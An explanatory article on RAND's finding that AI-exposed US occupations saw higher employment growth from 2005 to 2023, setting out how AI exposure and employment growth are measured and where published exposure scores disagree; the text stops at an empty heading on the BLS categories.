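# RAND's finding that AI-exposed occupations saw higher employment growth, 2005 to 2023

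## What do "AI exposure" and "employment growth" mean?

In November 2026 RAND, a US research institute, published research finding that American occupations with higher exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) had higher employment growth from 2005 to 2023. AI exposure is how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do or what people use it for. Employment growth is the percentage change in the number of people working in an occupation between two dates. The finding is a correlation across occupations, so it does not show whether AI added any of the jobs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period.

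### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology and work usually start by breaking each occupation into tasks. Their main source for the United States is O*NET, the Department of Labor's public database of the tasks, skills and activities of each occupation. O*NET covers roughly 1,000 occupations, according to Chanoi (2026) in *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work*, and groups their tasks into broader activities. Chanoi gives the example of "Thinking Creatively", which includes creating drink recipes, a task for bartenders, and developing data models and databases, a task for bioinformatics scientists.

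Researchers score an occupation's tasks first and then combine the scores into a figure for the occupation, because AI may help with some tasks and not others. A chatbot can propose a cocktail recipe, for example, but it can't wipe down the bar. If AI could do or speed up eight of an occupation's 20 tasks, and every task counts the same, the occupation's exposure is 40%. In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) combined task scores into a score for each occupation and then matched the occupations to Census employment data. Other researchers' scores differ in what they count as an overlap between AI's capabilities and a job's tasks.

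A known weakness of the method is that it treats tasks as separable. A teacher who hands grading to a machine may no longer notice which pupils have stopped following the lessons, and scoring each task separately misses that effect. Chanoi makes the more general point that there are probably spillovers between tasks that the framework cannot capture.

### Exposure, automation and augmentation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes US employment figures, now sorts occupations by exposure too. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS groups them by how much of their work AI technologies can complete or assist. That includes both work AI can do by itself and work it can help a person do, which are quite different.

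Automation means using technology to do a task in place of a worker, while augmentation means using it to help a worker do a task better or faster. Chanoi's example of a receptionist includes both. Grammar software can take over the proofreading entirely, which is automation. Voice-to-text software makes transcription quicker and more accurate, which is augmentation if the receptionist still does the transcribing. The task of greeting visitors does not change. Neither the BLS categories nor a typical exposure score separates automation from augmentation, so two occupations can have the same score even if AI replaces labor in one and assists it in the other.

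Exposure is also distinct from use. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, distinguish automation from "automation adoption", the deployment of the technology in real workplaces. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in who uses generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content). In most occupations with any users, fewer than half of workers used it.

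Research in this area also uses an older term, "routine task", for a manual or mental task that follows explicit rules. Fastening the same bolt on every car is routine, and so is copying invoice totals into a ledger. Conventional software and industrial machinery suit routine tasks because somebody can write the rules down. Much of modern AI instead uses machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data without a programmer spelling out the rules. It can therefore take on tasks such as drafting a letter or judging whether a photograph shows a tumor, so an occupation can have few routine tasks and still have high AI exposure. Teachers fall somewhere in the middle on exposure. According to Anthropic (2026), the developer of the chatbot Claude, AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom.

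None of this settles what happens to the number of jobs. BLS states outright that exposure does not imply job loss, productivity gains, wage effects or any particular probability of automation. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose 100 analysts write 1,000 reports a year, ten each, and AI raises the output of each analyst to 12.5. The number of analysts their employers need is the number of reports customers want, divided by 12.5:

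| Reports customers want | Analysts needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | −20% |
| 1,250 | 100 | none |
| 1,500 | 120 | +20% |

The analysts' exposure is the same in every row. The rows differ in how many more reports people buy, perhaps because each one has become cheaper. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) allows for the same possibility and adds reasons why an occupation may survive even when AI can do many of its tasks: customers want to deal with a person, an institution needs someone to hold accountable, or the work requires physical presence.

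Occupations exposed to AI can shrink or grow. The Daily Herald reported that credit authorizers, checkers and clerks, one of 18 occupations that BLS singled out in 2024 in connection with AI, lost 26.2% of their jobs between May 2022 and May 2025, though that figure does not separate the effect of AI from other changes in lending. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* lists accountants, information security analysts and engineers among the exposed occupations that forecasters expect to grow. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* also does not treat exposure as a forecast of decline. It puts 18% of US jobs at high risk of automation, 24% in occupations that will reorganize, 12% in occupations that will grow with AI, and 46% in occupations that will see less immediate change. These are an AI company's own projections, and another analyst could sort the jobs differently.

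### Employment growth

The formula for employment growth is short:

growth = (workers at the end − workers at the start) ÷ workers at the start × 100%

If a hypothetical occupation had 1,000,000 workers in 2005 and 1,300,000 in 2023, its employment grew by 300,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 30%. If another grew from 1,000,000 to 1,100,000, its growth was 10%. The yearly rate is the constant rate that would produce the same total growth over the eighteen years, with each year's growth building on the year before. For the first occupation, it is 1.3 to the power of 1/18, minus 1, or about 1.5% a year. For the second, it is about 0.5% a year.

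"Higher employment growth" is relative, so an occupation can have it while losing jobs. An occupation that shrank by 2% had higher growth than one that shrank by 10%. The measure compares employment only in 2005 and 2023, so an occupation that lost many jobs in the recession of 2008 and 2009 or the pandemic of 2020 and then recovered can show the same growth as one whose employment never changed. Because it is a headcount, it also doesn't measure pay, hours or which people hold the jobs.

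When researchers average growth over many occupations, they have to decide how much each one counts. For example, the highly exposed group might consist of two occupations. One has 1,900,000 workers and does not grow, and the other grows by 60%, from 100,000 workers to 160,000. If each occupation counts equally, average growth is (0% + 60%) ÷ 2, or 30%. If each is weighted by its number of workers at the start, average growth is 3%, because the group gained 60,000 jobs on a base of 2,000,000. Both averages are correct, but only the second measures growth in the group's total employment. The 30% is the average growth rate of the occupations regardless of their size, so reading it as growth in the number of jobs would overstate that growth tenfold.

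Weighting by workers at the end of the period would give 4.7% in this example, because the occupation that grew would count for more. Counting occupations equally also has a practical drawback. Employment estimates for very small occupations tend to be noisy, and an unweighted average gives them as much weight as a reliable estimate for an occupation of two million people.

Some published measures count each occupation once, while others weight occupations by employment. BLS ranks each occupation by the percentage of other occupations with lower exposure scores, regardless of how many people work in each. An occupation that scores higher than 90% of others therefore may not score higher than the occupations held by 90% of workers. OpenAI's 18% is the share of 147.9 million jobs at high risk, and the share of its 921 occupations at high risk could be quite different.

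### Changes in the occupation codes

Comparing an occupation's employment in 2005 and 2023 assumes that the occupation was defined the same way in both years, but in official statistics it often was not. Federal agencies sort jobs using a numbered list called the Standard Occupational Classification, which the government revised in 2010 and 2018. The 2000 edition counted nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe) as registered nurses, while the 2010 edition gave them their own code. Comparing the two codes over time without adjusting for this change would count the reclassification as job losses among registered nurses and job growth among nurse practitioners, even though those nurses had not changed jobs.

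Researchers handle changes in occupation codes with a crosswalk, a table that matches old codes to new ones. When one code has split, they can merge the new codes back into the old category. This keeps the counts comparable but loses detail, and the merged occupations may differ in AI exposure. Researchers can instead divide the old count. If a later survey shows that 70% of the people under a former code now belong to one new occupation and 30% to another, they can split an earlier count of 100,000 into 70,000 and 30,000. This preserves the detail but assumes that the proportions were the same in the earlier year. If the proportions were changing, the method will assign growth to the wrong occupation.

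Exposure scores also have to be converted to a common classification, since their creators used different lists of occupations. BLS had to convert five sets of scores to the 2018 classification. Of the 4,155 scores it needed (831 occupations times five sources), 211 were missing, affecting 75 occupations, and BLS estimated them from the other data. BLS warns that both the conversions and the estimates can change which category an occupation falls into.

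Growth is easy to miss in an occupation that barely existed at the start of the period, and a crosswalk does not solve this problem. Wind turbine technicians, for example, got their own code only in 2010, so there is no 2005 figure from which to calculate their growth. Earlier workers were counted in a broader category, if they were counted at all. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* identifies a related gap in studies of AI and hiring, which cover occupations that exist today and have available data, while AI may also create entirely new ones.

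### The AI in use from 2005 to 2023

"AI" covers a long run of technologies, and what workers could actually get hold of changed a great deal over the period.

| Years | AI in use or newly available |
|---|---|
| 2005–2011 | Machine learning in spam filters, web search, product recommendations and checks for card fraud; free online translation; Apple's voice assistant Siri (2011) |
| 2012–2016 | Deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, brings large gains in recognizing images and speech |
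| 2017–2021 | Better translation and text prediction; early large language models, which process and generate text, reach software developers, among them OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) |
| 2022 | Image generators and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot go on general release; OpenAI launches ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | Chatbots spread at work and at home; OpenAI releases the more capable GPT-4 in March |

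Much of the AI in the upper rows ran in the background. A bank's fraud model or a retailer's recommendation engine could change the work of a whole department even if most of the staff never operated it. Generative AI, which office workers use directly, came late in the period. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so generative AI was in wide use for only about the last of the eighteen years.

Of the five sources that BLS combined, three rate what AI could do in theory, based on its capabilities in mid-2023 or earlier, and two of those three concern large language models. A researcher can compare an occupation's exposure score with its growth since 2005, but an accountant in 2010 could not use a language model. For most of the period, the score identifies a kind of work, often desk work with text and numbers, and is a poor measure of how much AI anyone was using.

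AI adoption had barely begun even in 2023, the final year of the period. Only 4% of manufacturers used AI early that year, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Digital Watch's *AI reshaping the US labour market*. Companies were talking about AI much more than they were using it. Mentions of "generative AI" on earnings calls worldwide rose from five in December 2022 to 390 in June 2023, according to a count cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force* (Sytsma and Sousa, 2023), an earlier and separate RAND report. AI systems were also far weaker in 2023 than a year later. On SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering, AI solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to figures cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025).

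## What did RAND's 2023 study of AI patents find?

An earlier RAND study of AI exposure and employment, from October 2023, had mixed results. Sytsma and Sousa compared the tasks of American occupations with the inventions in US patents. Occupations more exposed to language and speech technology had generally grown faster since 1990, but among the most routine occupations, the more exposed ones had grown more slowly. Four of the eight kinds of AI in the study had no clear relationship with employment growth.

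### Matching patents to tasks

Sytsma and Sousa treated a patent for something a worker does as a sign that technology could do, or help with, part of the job. They took almost 18,000 task descriptions from O*NET and the titles of about 8 million patents that the US government granted from 1976 to 2020. That makes about 144 billion possible pairs, too many for people to read, so they used BERT for Patents, a version of a Google language model with extra training on more than 100 million patents.

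The model converts each task and each patent title into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score from −1 (opposite meanings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a complete match). Sytsma and Sousa counted a patent as a match for a task if their score was at least 0.80. A looser cutoff of 0.75 produced many more matches, some of them poor, but the overall results were similar.

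Photonics engineers develop technology that uses light, and one of their tasks is to design new crystals. The closest patent, on designing and making optical materials, scored 0.88. The next three scored 0.85 or 0.86, so all four counted. For general maintenance workers' task of installing and repairing wiring, pipes and machinery, only one patent counted, a method of joining pipes that scored 0.82. For the task of delivering tickets, cards and money to bingo callers, the closest patent was for redeeming discount coupons with a camera phone. It scored 0.77, so it did not count.

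The coupon patent shows a weakness of the method. The model links words that tend to appear together, and Sytsma and Sousa acknowledged that it does so even when the match is poor. A higher cutoff removes many bad matches, but the inventions in the remaining matches may still not be able to do the task.

The next step was to combine the matches into a score for each occupation and year:

exposure = sum over the occupation's tasks of [100 × (matches for the task ÷ matches for all tasks) × importance of the task]

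Importance is a rating from 1 to 5 that O*NET collects from workers or experts. Suppose an occupation has two tasks, in a year with 1,000,000 matches across all occupations' tasks. The first task has 500 matches and an importance of 4, so it adds 100 × 0.0005 × 4, or 0.2. The second has 100 matches and an importance of 2, so it adds 0.02. The occupation's exposure that year is 0.22. Sytsma and Sousa summed the yearly scores from 1976 onward to get cumulative exposure.

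Exposure is relative because the formula divides by all matches. Textile operators were the most exposed occupation in 1980 but only the seventh most exposed in 2020, because patents related to other work had grown faster. The formula also adds up tasks without averaging them, so an occupation with a longer task list in O*NET tends to score higher. And it counts every matching patent equally, so a dozen minor variations on a device count for more than one breakthrough.

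### Which occupations had the most exposure

By 1989, every occupation had some exposure to some type of patent, so exposure alone did not distinguish occupations. Sytsma and Sousa called an occupation's workers highly exposed if its score was at least one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) above the average. To separate AI from other technology, they used an existing dataset in which a machine-learning program had sorted AI patents into eight kinds.

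| Kind of AI | What it covers | Workers in highly exposed occupations, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and control | Making and carrying out plans to reach a goal | 15% |
| Knowledge processing | Storing facts and deriving new ones | 14% |
| Machine learning | Learning patterns from data | 10% |
| Computer vision | Interpreting images and video | 9% |
| AI hardware | Equipment built to run AI software | 7% |
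| Speech recognition | Understanding speech and responding to it | 5% |
| Natural language processing | Understanding and producing human language | 4% |
| Evolutionary computation | Solving problems by imitating evolution | 2% |

The top row of this table shows the study's headline figure, that up to 15% of workers were highly exposed to AI in 2019. One occupation can be highly exposed to several kinds of AI, so adding up the rows would count some workers more than once.

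The 15% also doesn't measure how much work AI could do. Occupations counted as highly exposed if they scored more than one standard deviation above the average, so if every occupation's exposure had doubled, the same occupations would have qualified and the figure would still have been 15%. In a normal distribution, about 16% of cases lie that far above the average.

Captioners, who write running transcripts of speech for people with hearing difficulties, had the highest exposure to both natural language processing and speech recognition, as one would expect. Other rankings are harder to explain. Search marketing strategists, who try to get companies noticed in web searches, ranked first for AI hardware and for planning and control, and critical care nurses ranked third for machine learning.

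Exposure had also moved toward occupations that require more education. For patents of all kinds, occupations open to people without a high school diploma had the highest exposure in the early years and those requiring a college degree had the lowest, but by 2020 the order had reversed. For AI patents alone, exposure had generally been low throughout in occupations requiring less education, and had risen since the late 1990s in those requiring a degree. In 1980 the most exposed occupations paid slightly less than the median wage, but by 2020 the best-paid occupations were the most exposed.

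In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2023), their web summary of the study, Sytsma and Sousa wrote that occupations with a lot of routine mental work, such as proofreaders, bill collectors and nuclear reactor operators, were almost always the most exposed. The exception was machine learning, whose patents since the 2000s had been most closely associated with nonroutine mental work, such as that of college teachers and education administrators.

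Routine mental work and college degrees were both associated with exposure to AI. These findings are compatible, since routine tasks can require a lot of knowledge, as a reactor operator's do. The analysis of tasks also held the other kinds of task constant, so it did not compare typical routine occupations with typical graduate ones.

### Exposure and employment growth from 1990 to 2019

For employment growth, Sytsma and Sousa used census data on 261 occupations. They counted full-time-equivalent workers, so two people on half-time hours count as one, and stopped at 2019 to keep the pandemic out of the figures. For each kind of AI they estimated an equation of this form:

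employment growth = a + b × exposure + c × routine intensity + d × (exposure × routine intensity)

Routine intensity measures how much routine tasks outweigh nonroutine ones in an occupation. Routine intensity and exposure are both expressed in standard deviations from the average. The last term, the study's main focus, lets the relationship between exposure and growth differ between routine and nonroutine occupations.

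For natural language processing, b was 0.20 and d was −0.18. In an occupation of average routine intensity, one standard deviation more exposure therefore went with employment growth 20 percentage points higher over the 29 years. In an occupation two standard deviations more routine than average, the figure is 0.20 − (2 × 0.18), or −0.16, so growth was 16 points lower. The same arithmetic gives the other figures in this table:

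| Kind of AI | Very nonroutine occupations | Average occupations | Very routine occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | +56 points | +20 | −16 |
| Speech recognition | +45 | +17 | −11 |
| Computer vision | +22 | −2 | −26 |
| Evolutionary computation | +57 | +9 | −39 |

These are differences in growth between more and less exposed occupations, so a minus sign does not mean that an occupation lost jobs.

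Sytsma and Sousa give different lists of the kinds of AI associated with weaker growth in routine occupations. The report's key findings list natural language processing, speech recognition and evolutionary computation, and its discussion of the results adds computer vision. The web summary includes computer vision but omits evolutionary computation, even though evolutionary computation has the largest estimated drop for very routine occupations.

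The evidence is strongest for language and speech. The interaction terms (d in the equation) for computer vision and evolutionary computation were statistically significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in ten. Sytsma and Sousa ran nine such equations, one for each kind of AI and one for all patents together, so one false positive at that level would be unsurprising. For planning and control, knowledge processing, machine learning and AI hardware, neither exposure nor its interaction with routine intensity was significant. Those four include the three kinds of AI with the largest shares of highly exposed workers.

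Even for language and speech, the relationship between exposure and employment growth is negative only in a minority of occupations, those with routine intensity more than about 1.1 standard deviations above average for language or 1.2 for speech. If routine intensity follows a bell curve, that is roughly one occupation in eight. In the others, more exposure went with growth that was higher, or at least no lower.

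Routine intensity predicted employment growth better than AI exposure did. At average AI exposure, a one-standard-deviation increase in routine intensity, about the difference between an industrial machine repairer and a cashier, was associated with employment growth about 25 percentage points lower. The equations explained only 11% to 15% of the variation in growth between occupations. Most of that came from routine intensity, since the equation for AI hardware explained 11% even though exposure made almost no difference there.

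Sytsma and Sousa suggested that AI can make some workers more productive, leading firms to hire more of them, while it replaces others who specialize in routine tasks. Their results fit that explanation but do not establish it, and they described the results as correlations. Their equations leave out education and demand for what an occupation produces, for example. Exposure is also cumulative through 2019, while growth is measured from 1990, so a 2018 patent counts toward an occupation's exposure even if the occupation grew mostly in the 1990s.

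Using recent task descriptions creates a related problem. If software took over the routine parts of an occupation in the 1990s, O*NET's 2022 descriptions may show the nonroutine work that was left. The occupation would then look as if it had always been nonroutine. Sytsma and Sousa recognized that technology can change tasks, but consistent task data going back decades are hard to assemble.

### What patents miss

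A patent is evidence that someone invented something and sought legal protection for it, but not that a company built the invention or an employer bought it. Sytsma and Sousa defined exposure as using technology to perform an occupation's tasks, but their data contain no information on use, a limitation they acknowledged in the study. An occupation can therefore have high measured exposure because inventors filed many patents for inventions that were never used.

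Patents also miss much of the AI that people use, because companies can keep software secret or publish it openly without patenting it. Sytsma and Sousa gave ChatGPT as an example of an unpatented technology. The patents they studied stop in 2020, before generative AI came into wide use. One task that matched no patents was asking speakers to clarify topics, which chatbots can now do with their users.

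These gaps limit how far the study's findings apply to the present. Its category of natural language processing covers decades of older technology, such as machine translation, whose relationship with jobs may not hold for chatbots. Sytsma and Sousa expected that the relationship might change as new tools became better at nonroutine tasks. Many nonroutine occupations grew along with their exposure up to 2019, but AI that can do more of their work could affect them differently.

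### RAND on AI and jobs in 2024 and 2025

RAND published more on AI and work over the next two years, much of it about policy or the economy as a whole. *AI and the U.S. Workforce*, an October 2024 issue of RAND's policy newsletter, introduced a publication by dozens of RAND researchers on preparing workers for AI, with job displacement and retraining among the concerns.

Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, used an economic model that distinguishes horizontal automation, which replaces human labor in new tasks, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. Sytsma tested 81 combinations of policies across thousands of possible futures. All of the best-performing combinations included strong incentives for vertical automation, whether the aim was growth or lower inequality. These results come from simulations, so they do not show how AI has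 affected employment so far.

RAND's *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (September 2025) described possible productivity gains but "limited visibility into impacts on the labor market".

A month later, RAND researchers Welburn and Nygaard were more optimistic in *AI Is Making Jobs, Not Taking Them*, a commentary for the financial magazine Barron's. Using Census Bureau data from businesses, they found that more businesses reported adding workers because of AI than cutting them. They also found that adoption was slow and uneven, with just above 2% of businesses using AI in transportation and warehousing, about 10% in finance and insurance, and 25% in information technology.

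The evidence does not fully support the headline, because the comparison counts businesses rather than jobs. If ten small firms each hired two people because of AI and one large firm cut 50, most of the firms would report gains while total employment fell by 30. The businesses also had to judge for themselves whether AI caused a change in staffing. Welburn and Nygaard wrote that AI appeared to be increasing employment "at least so far", and noted that a substantial share of businesses planned to replace human tasks with it soon.

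In December, Sytsma (2025) returned to the pace of change in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, arguing that AI's economic effects may take a long time to appear, as those of electricity and the internet did. On that view, employment figures from a technology's first years are a poor guide to its eventual effect. But employers may act on their expectations well before that effect appears. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a RAND commentary from early November 2026, warned that if employers or governments assume permanent automation is imminent, training and career pipelines could collapse, leaving too few people to do essential work.

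## Do different measures of AI exposure pick out the same occupations?

Desk work scores higher than physical work on most measures of AI exposure, but the measures often differ on particular occupations. RAND's 2023 study scored occupations by their overlap with patents. Other researchers judge what AI could do, count what people use it for, or ask workers whether they use it. Data entry keyers, for example, are near the top of one measure based on records of chatbot use, yet only about a quarter of them said in a national survey that they use generative AI at work.

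### Scores for what AI could do

In 2021, Felten, Raj and Seamans published a widely used AI exposure score based on human abilities rather than tasks. They chose ten areas in which AI was advancing quickly, including reading comprehension, image recognition, translation and strategy games, and 52 abilities that O*NET lists for occupations, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Steele and Cruz (2026) explain in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that 2,000 people on an online marketplace for small paid tasks judged whether each kind of AI could be used for each ability. An occupation's score combines the ratings of its abilities, giving more weight to those that matter most in the job.

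The scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and range from −2.67 to 1.53. Genetic counselors and financial examiners are at the top. Genetic counselors explain inherited health risks to patients, so their work relies heavily on language and reasoning. But a score based on abilities can't be used to distinguish writing an explanation from giving it in person to a worried patient.

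In *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2023), human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the language model could achieve this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two score 1, four score 0.5 and four score 0, its exposure is (2 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4.

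The half point for tasks that need more software has a large effect on the results. In the example, exposure would be 0.2 if those tasks counted for nothing and 0.6 if they counted in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, calculated how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5 on GPT-4's ratings. They found 36.2 million with the half point, 5.5 million with no credit for those tasks, and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can show which weight is right, because it depends on how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet.

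Mouchel and colleagues also had seven newer AI models rate the tasks again. They gave the models recent news and research, along with information about working conditions, and told them to base each rating on the part of the task that takes the most time. They then weighted the models' ratings to fit records of how people use Claude. Some occupations moved a long way:

| Occupation | GPT-4's ratings, 2023 | New ratings, 2026 |
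|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

These are some of the largest changes. Across all occupations, the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models, the instructions and the definition of current AI all changed at the same time, so the comparison with GPT-4 does not show which change affected a given occupation's score.

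The new ratings may not be better, either. They put 304 of the 1,288 tasks for which people had used Claude in the "no exposure" class, though people can use AI for a task without halving the time it takes. They also give court reporters a low score, whereas in RAND's 2023 study captioners, who do similar work, had the highest exposure to both language and speech technology.

### Records of what people use AI for

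Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure" in March 2026. It starts from the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings and counts a task only if it scored 0.5 or 1 there and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude (at least 100 observations, according to Mouchel and colleagues). Each qualifying task gets a weight, which ranges from 0.5 if people only use Claude to assist them with the task to 1 if Claude always does it for them. A task that Claude does for people in 40% of cases gets 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.7. The occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

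Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

Actual use of AI falls far short of possible use, even in the occupations that use it most. Language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, according to the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33%. Language models could also speed up authorizing drug refills in theory, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. The company suggests that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks can all hold back use.

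Part of the gap comes from how the measure works. If people used Claude for every feasible task but always as an assistant, coverage would be only 47%, half of 94%. The measure also leaves out work people do with other companies' AI. The share of tasks for which these workers use AI could therefore be a good deal higher than 33%.

Observed exposure uses theoretical ratings as a filter, so it is not an independent check on them. It has a correlation of 0.64 with the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings across occupations, but some of that agreement comes from the filter. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same objection to treating such a hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption. The filter removes little, however, since tasks with a theoretical rating of 0 accounted for just 3% of the Claude use that Anthropic recorded.

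Microsoft's "AI applicability score" is based on 200,000 American conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, not on the theoretical ratings. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) classified what the user wanted to achieve separately from what the AI did. If a user asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two had no work activity in common.

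For each occupation, they added up the following product over its work activities, leaving out activities that made up less than 0.05% of Copilot use:

score = sum of (share of the occupation's work × completion rate × share of conversations with at least moderate scope)

The completion rate is how often the AI completed the user's task. Scope is how much of the activity the AI showed it could handle. Suppose an activity makes up 20% of a job, the AI completes it 80% of the time, and half of the conversations have at least moderate scope. The activity then adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the job's score. Tomlinson and colleagues averaged two scores, one based on users' goals and the other on the AI's actions.

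Sales, computer and mathematical work, and office and administrative support were among the groups with the highest Microsoft scores. Those scores had a correlation with the theoretical ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* of 0.73 across individual occupations and 0.91 across broad occupational groups. This is better evidence for the theoretical ratings than their overlap with observed exposure, because Microsoft's score was not constrained by them.

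Both companies' chat records usually don't reveal the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues note that more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in an OpenAI dataset were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a contract may be counted as an editor. Microsoft's researchers reduced this problem by sorting conversations into 332 general activities that many occupations share, instead of thousands of occupation-specific tasks.

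### A survey of workers

Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher avoided the problem by asking people what they do. Their August 2026 paper uses four rounds of an online survey conducted between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. Respondents gave their occupation and saw the ten most important activities listed for it in O*NET. They selected the activities they did, and those who used generative AI at work then said which of these it regularly helped with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

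Bick and colleagues then tested how well six exposure scores predicted the share of workers in each occupation who used it:

| Exposure score | Variation in use between occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) | 53% |
| *GPTs are GPTs*, full credit for additional software | 50% |
| *GPTs are GPTs*, half credit | 40% |
| Webb (2020), from AI patents | 23% |
| *GPTs are GPTs*, no credit | 5% |
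| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018), suitability for machine learning | 1% |

The best predictor of AI use dates from before ChatGPT. The narrowest version of the *GPTs are GPTs* measure, which counts only what a language model could do alone, predicted use much worse than the versions that also count what it could do with additional software. One possible reason is that chatbots have since gained abilities, such as searching the web and reading files, that would have required additional software in early 2023.

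The scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. Occupation explains about 18% of the variation in AI use between workers, and the two best scores explain 8% to 9%. Some people use AI for many of their tasks while others in the same occupation don't use it at all. According to Bick and colleagues, only 40% of occupations and less than 3% of tasks have at least half of workers using AI. The highest rate for any task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

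The survey records only the AI that people know they are using, so it can miss AI features built into other software. It also reports figures for occupations with as few as 20 respondents. Its finding that 61% of construction equipment operators use generative AI, three times what their exposure score predicted, may be partly noise.

### Where the rankings disagree

The three occupations in this table show how far the measures can diverge. Predicted use is the share of workers that Bick and colleagues would expect to use generative AI, based on the occupation's *GPTs are GPTs* score with full credit for additional software. They published predictions only for the occupations with the largest prediction errors, so the table has none for programmers.

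| Occupation | Observed exposure (Claude) | Predicted use | Actual use in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% (highest) | not published | 81% |
| Customer service representatives | second highest | 61% | 30% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% | 56% | 27% |

Programmers rank at or near the top in both the Claude records and the survey. The other two occupations look highly exposed in the Claude records, but most of their workers don't report using AI.

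These results can both be right because they measure different things. The survey figure is a share of people, while the Claude figure is a share of the occupation's work, and a task can qualify even if all of its use comes from a few large companies. Anthropic also says it increasingly sees customer service tasks in traffic from software that connects directly to Claude. If that software answers a customer without involving an employee, the employees who remain have no AI use to report, so a survey of workers could miss some of the automation that matters most for employment.

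Bick and colleagues suggest other explanations for the low figures in the survey. Clerical workers may have less technical skill or less reason to adopt AI, and privacy and compliance rules may prevent them from using it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The measures also differ on which occupations are most exposed. Genetic counselors rank first on the Felten score, while wastewater treatment operators rank near the top of Webb's patent score. The top occupations also depend on which ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* are used. Steele and Cruz used its ratings of how fully a language model could automate each task, and telephone operators and telemarketers ranked highest. A 2025 review used its exposure ratings, and survey researchers ranked highest, followed by interpreters and translators. Steele and Cruz concluded that the seven scores they compared do not rank jobs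 similarly.

Much of the agreement between measures seems to come from separating desk work from physical work. Across all tasks, the scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had a correlation of about 0.92 with those in *GPTs are GPTs*. Across only the tasks that passed a screen for physical work, the correlation was between 0.38 and 0.43. This is a large drop, though some drop is expected because correlations tend to be lower within a more uniform group.

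Some measures disagree because they cover different technologies. The measure in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which includes the automation of physical work, has a correlation of 0.31 with the Felten score and 0.14 with Webb's score for AI patents. Its physical component has a correlation of 0.72 with Webb's separate score for robot patents.

### Exposure and high pay

The 2025 review, by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, found that exposure measures were converging on high-wage jobs. It calculated the correlation between each measure and the median wages of occupations:

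| Measure | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2017) | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | −0.07 |
| Webb (2020) | 0.27 |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues (2023) | 0.28 |
| *GPTs are GPTs* | 0.42 |
| Septiandri and colleagues (2024) | 0.18 |

The sign changed because researchers changed their expectations of what machines could do. Frey and Osborne estimated the chance that computers could take over a whole occupation, and they treated creative and social skills as obstacles to automation, so many well-paid professions got low scores. Generative AI can write, draw and hold a conversation, so newer measures give much of the same work high scores.

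The newer measures are "converging" only in the sense that they point in the same direction. Two scores can both rise with pay and still pick out different well-paid occupations, because wages account for only part of the variation in exposure. That share is about 29% for the strongest positive correlation, 0.54, and 3% for the weakest, 0.18. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found more agreement at the level of broad occupational groups, where business and finance, computing, sales, and office support generally scored high.

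Because exposure scores are linked to pay, the choice of score can affect what a study finds about employment. If well-paid occupations grew faster than others over some period, a study using a recent score would tend to find that exposed occupations grew faster, while a study of the same jobs using Frey and Osborne's score would tend to find that they grew more slowly.

### The BLS categories

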